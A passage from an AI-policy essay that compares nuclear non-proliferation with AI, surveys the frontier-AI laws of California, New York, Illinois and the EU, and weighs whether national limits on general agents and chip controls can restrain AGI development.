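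Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. A power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but it also attracts attention from foreign intelligence and makes the country depend on foreign suppliers. In the mid-1970s, for example, the United States pressed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plutonium plant, partly by threatening to withhold support for its civilian reactors. Miller's findings differ from Fuhrmann's partly because Fuhrmann counted nuclear cooperation agreements, and a country can sign many of those without ever building a power station.

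The evidence suggests, on balance, that civilian nuclear aid increased the ability to build weapons, while supervision and dependence on suppliers often held back their use. Nobody has shown that electricity reduced any government's desire for a bomb. If AI follows the same pattern, verified tools will do little to satisfy a state that wants AGI for military reasons, but supplying them could give suppliers some influence over that state. For example, a vendor could stop repairing proofs and updating world models for a country that broke an agreement.

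That influence would be much weaker than that of reactor suppliers, because a country can copy software and maintain it alone, especially if the proof tools are open source, as ARIA's are. On the other hand, a finished grid controller contains nothing as directly useful for building AGI as plutonium is for building a bomb. The frontier models, proof-search systems and training problems used to make the controller are a closer parallel to a plutonium plant. Companies also want general agents for profit, so governments have to control many more parties to restrain AI than they did to restrain nuclear weapons.

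### What current laws require

No law in force in Europe or the United States contains Aguirre's combination of compute caps and strict liability. The three American state laws on frontier AI deal mainly with disclosure:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
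| Usual deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

California's law applies to general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that these developers must publish how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. The law does not make them liable for the harm their models cause, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly.

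Illinois's law carries maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens cannot sue under it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Anthropic earned the equivalent of the first-violation maximum every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as similar enough to form a national standard in practice.

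The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers only models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Narrow tools such as grid controllers have a small advantage because the Act does not cover them. But this is true whether or not they are verified, and the Act imposes the same duties for a general chatbot as for a general agent of the same size. Laws like this barely affect the choice between a tool and an agent, because complying with them costs very little compared with the revenue from agents.

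Illinois legislators have also considered a bill that would move away from Aguirre's position. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, introduced in February 2026, would protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating products by their danger, but it can treat a verified tool more strictly than an agent. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* defines these components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure. The small verified program that blocks dangerous commands fits this definition more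 clearly than the neural network that proposes them. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply to an agent that writes the operator's letters.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the high-risk classification in the Commission's draft guidelines as a "narrow gateway" that requires a system to meet several conditions at once. An agent sold for the same safety job would also be high-risk. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026.

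Under separate rules for general models, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it (ai-act-law.eu). The European Commission adds that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive in giving it that status. This is the closest current law comes to penalizing agency, although the status brings extra safety duties rather than a ban.

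A proof also doesn't yet bring a vendor any clear legal benefit in Europe. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards had appeared, on quality management. A future standard could accept a proof certificate as evidence of robustness, which would reward verification without a new law.

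### Limits that bind only some countries

The strongest objection to relying on law is that a national limit may only move development abroad. If Britain banned general agents, developers could train them in another country, and companies there could use them to undersell British competitors. Aguirre concedes that a developer can generally escape a local ban by moving. He adds that the EU's law exempts military AI and cannot stop companies from developing dangerous systems elsewhere.

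A large market can influence developers elsewhere, because anyone who wants to sell in Illinois or the EU must follow the rules there, wherever they train their models. But this doesn't constrain those who don't need the market, such as a state building AGI for its armed forces or a developer whose customers are mostly elsewhere. In Dalrymple's game, a country that waits while its rival races does far worse than if it had raced too, however good its tools are.

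Aguirre's answer depends on the most advanced chips. Only ASML makes the machines needed to print them, and a few other companies design and manufacture nearly all of them. The United States could therefore begin with a pause that it would lift if other countries refused to join. Members of a later agreement would deny advanced chips to outsiders and help one another manage their AI. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade with non-members and funded poorer countries' switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals. Members of the AI agreement could also receive verified tools.

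This answer holds only while the supply of chips stays concentrated, and China is spending heavily to change that. Trade restrictions are also harder to enforce against agents than they were against CFCs. Customs officers can find a banned gas in a refrigerator, but no test shows whether agents designed the refrigerator or ran the factory that built it.

A national limit on general agents would push some kinds of work abroad more than others. Power grids, water systems and hospitals cannot move to a country with looser rules, and they include some of the best markets for verified tools. A government could act alone to bar general agents from their control systems and lose little. Software, design and office work can move easily, and agents have their greatest advantage in that work. So a country acting alone could create a protected market for verified tools but have almost no effect on how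 fast anyone builds AGI.
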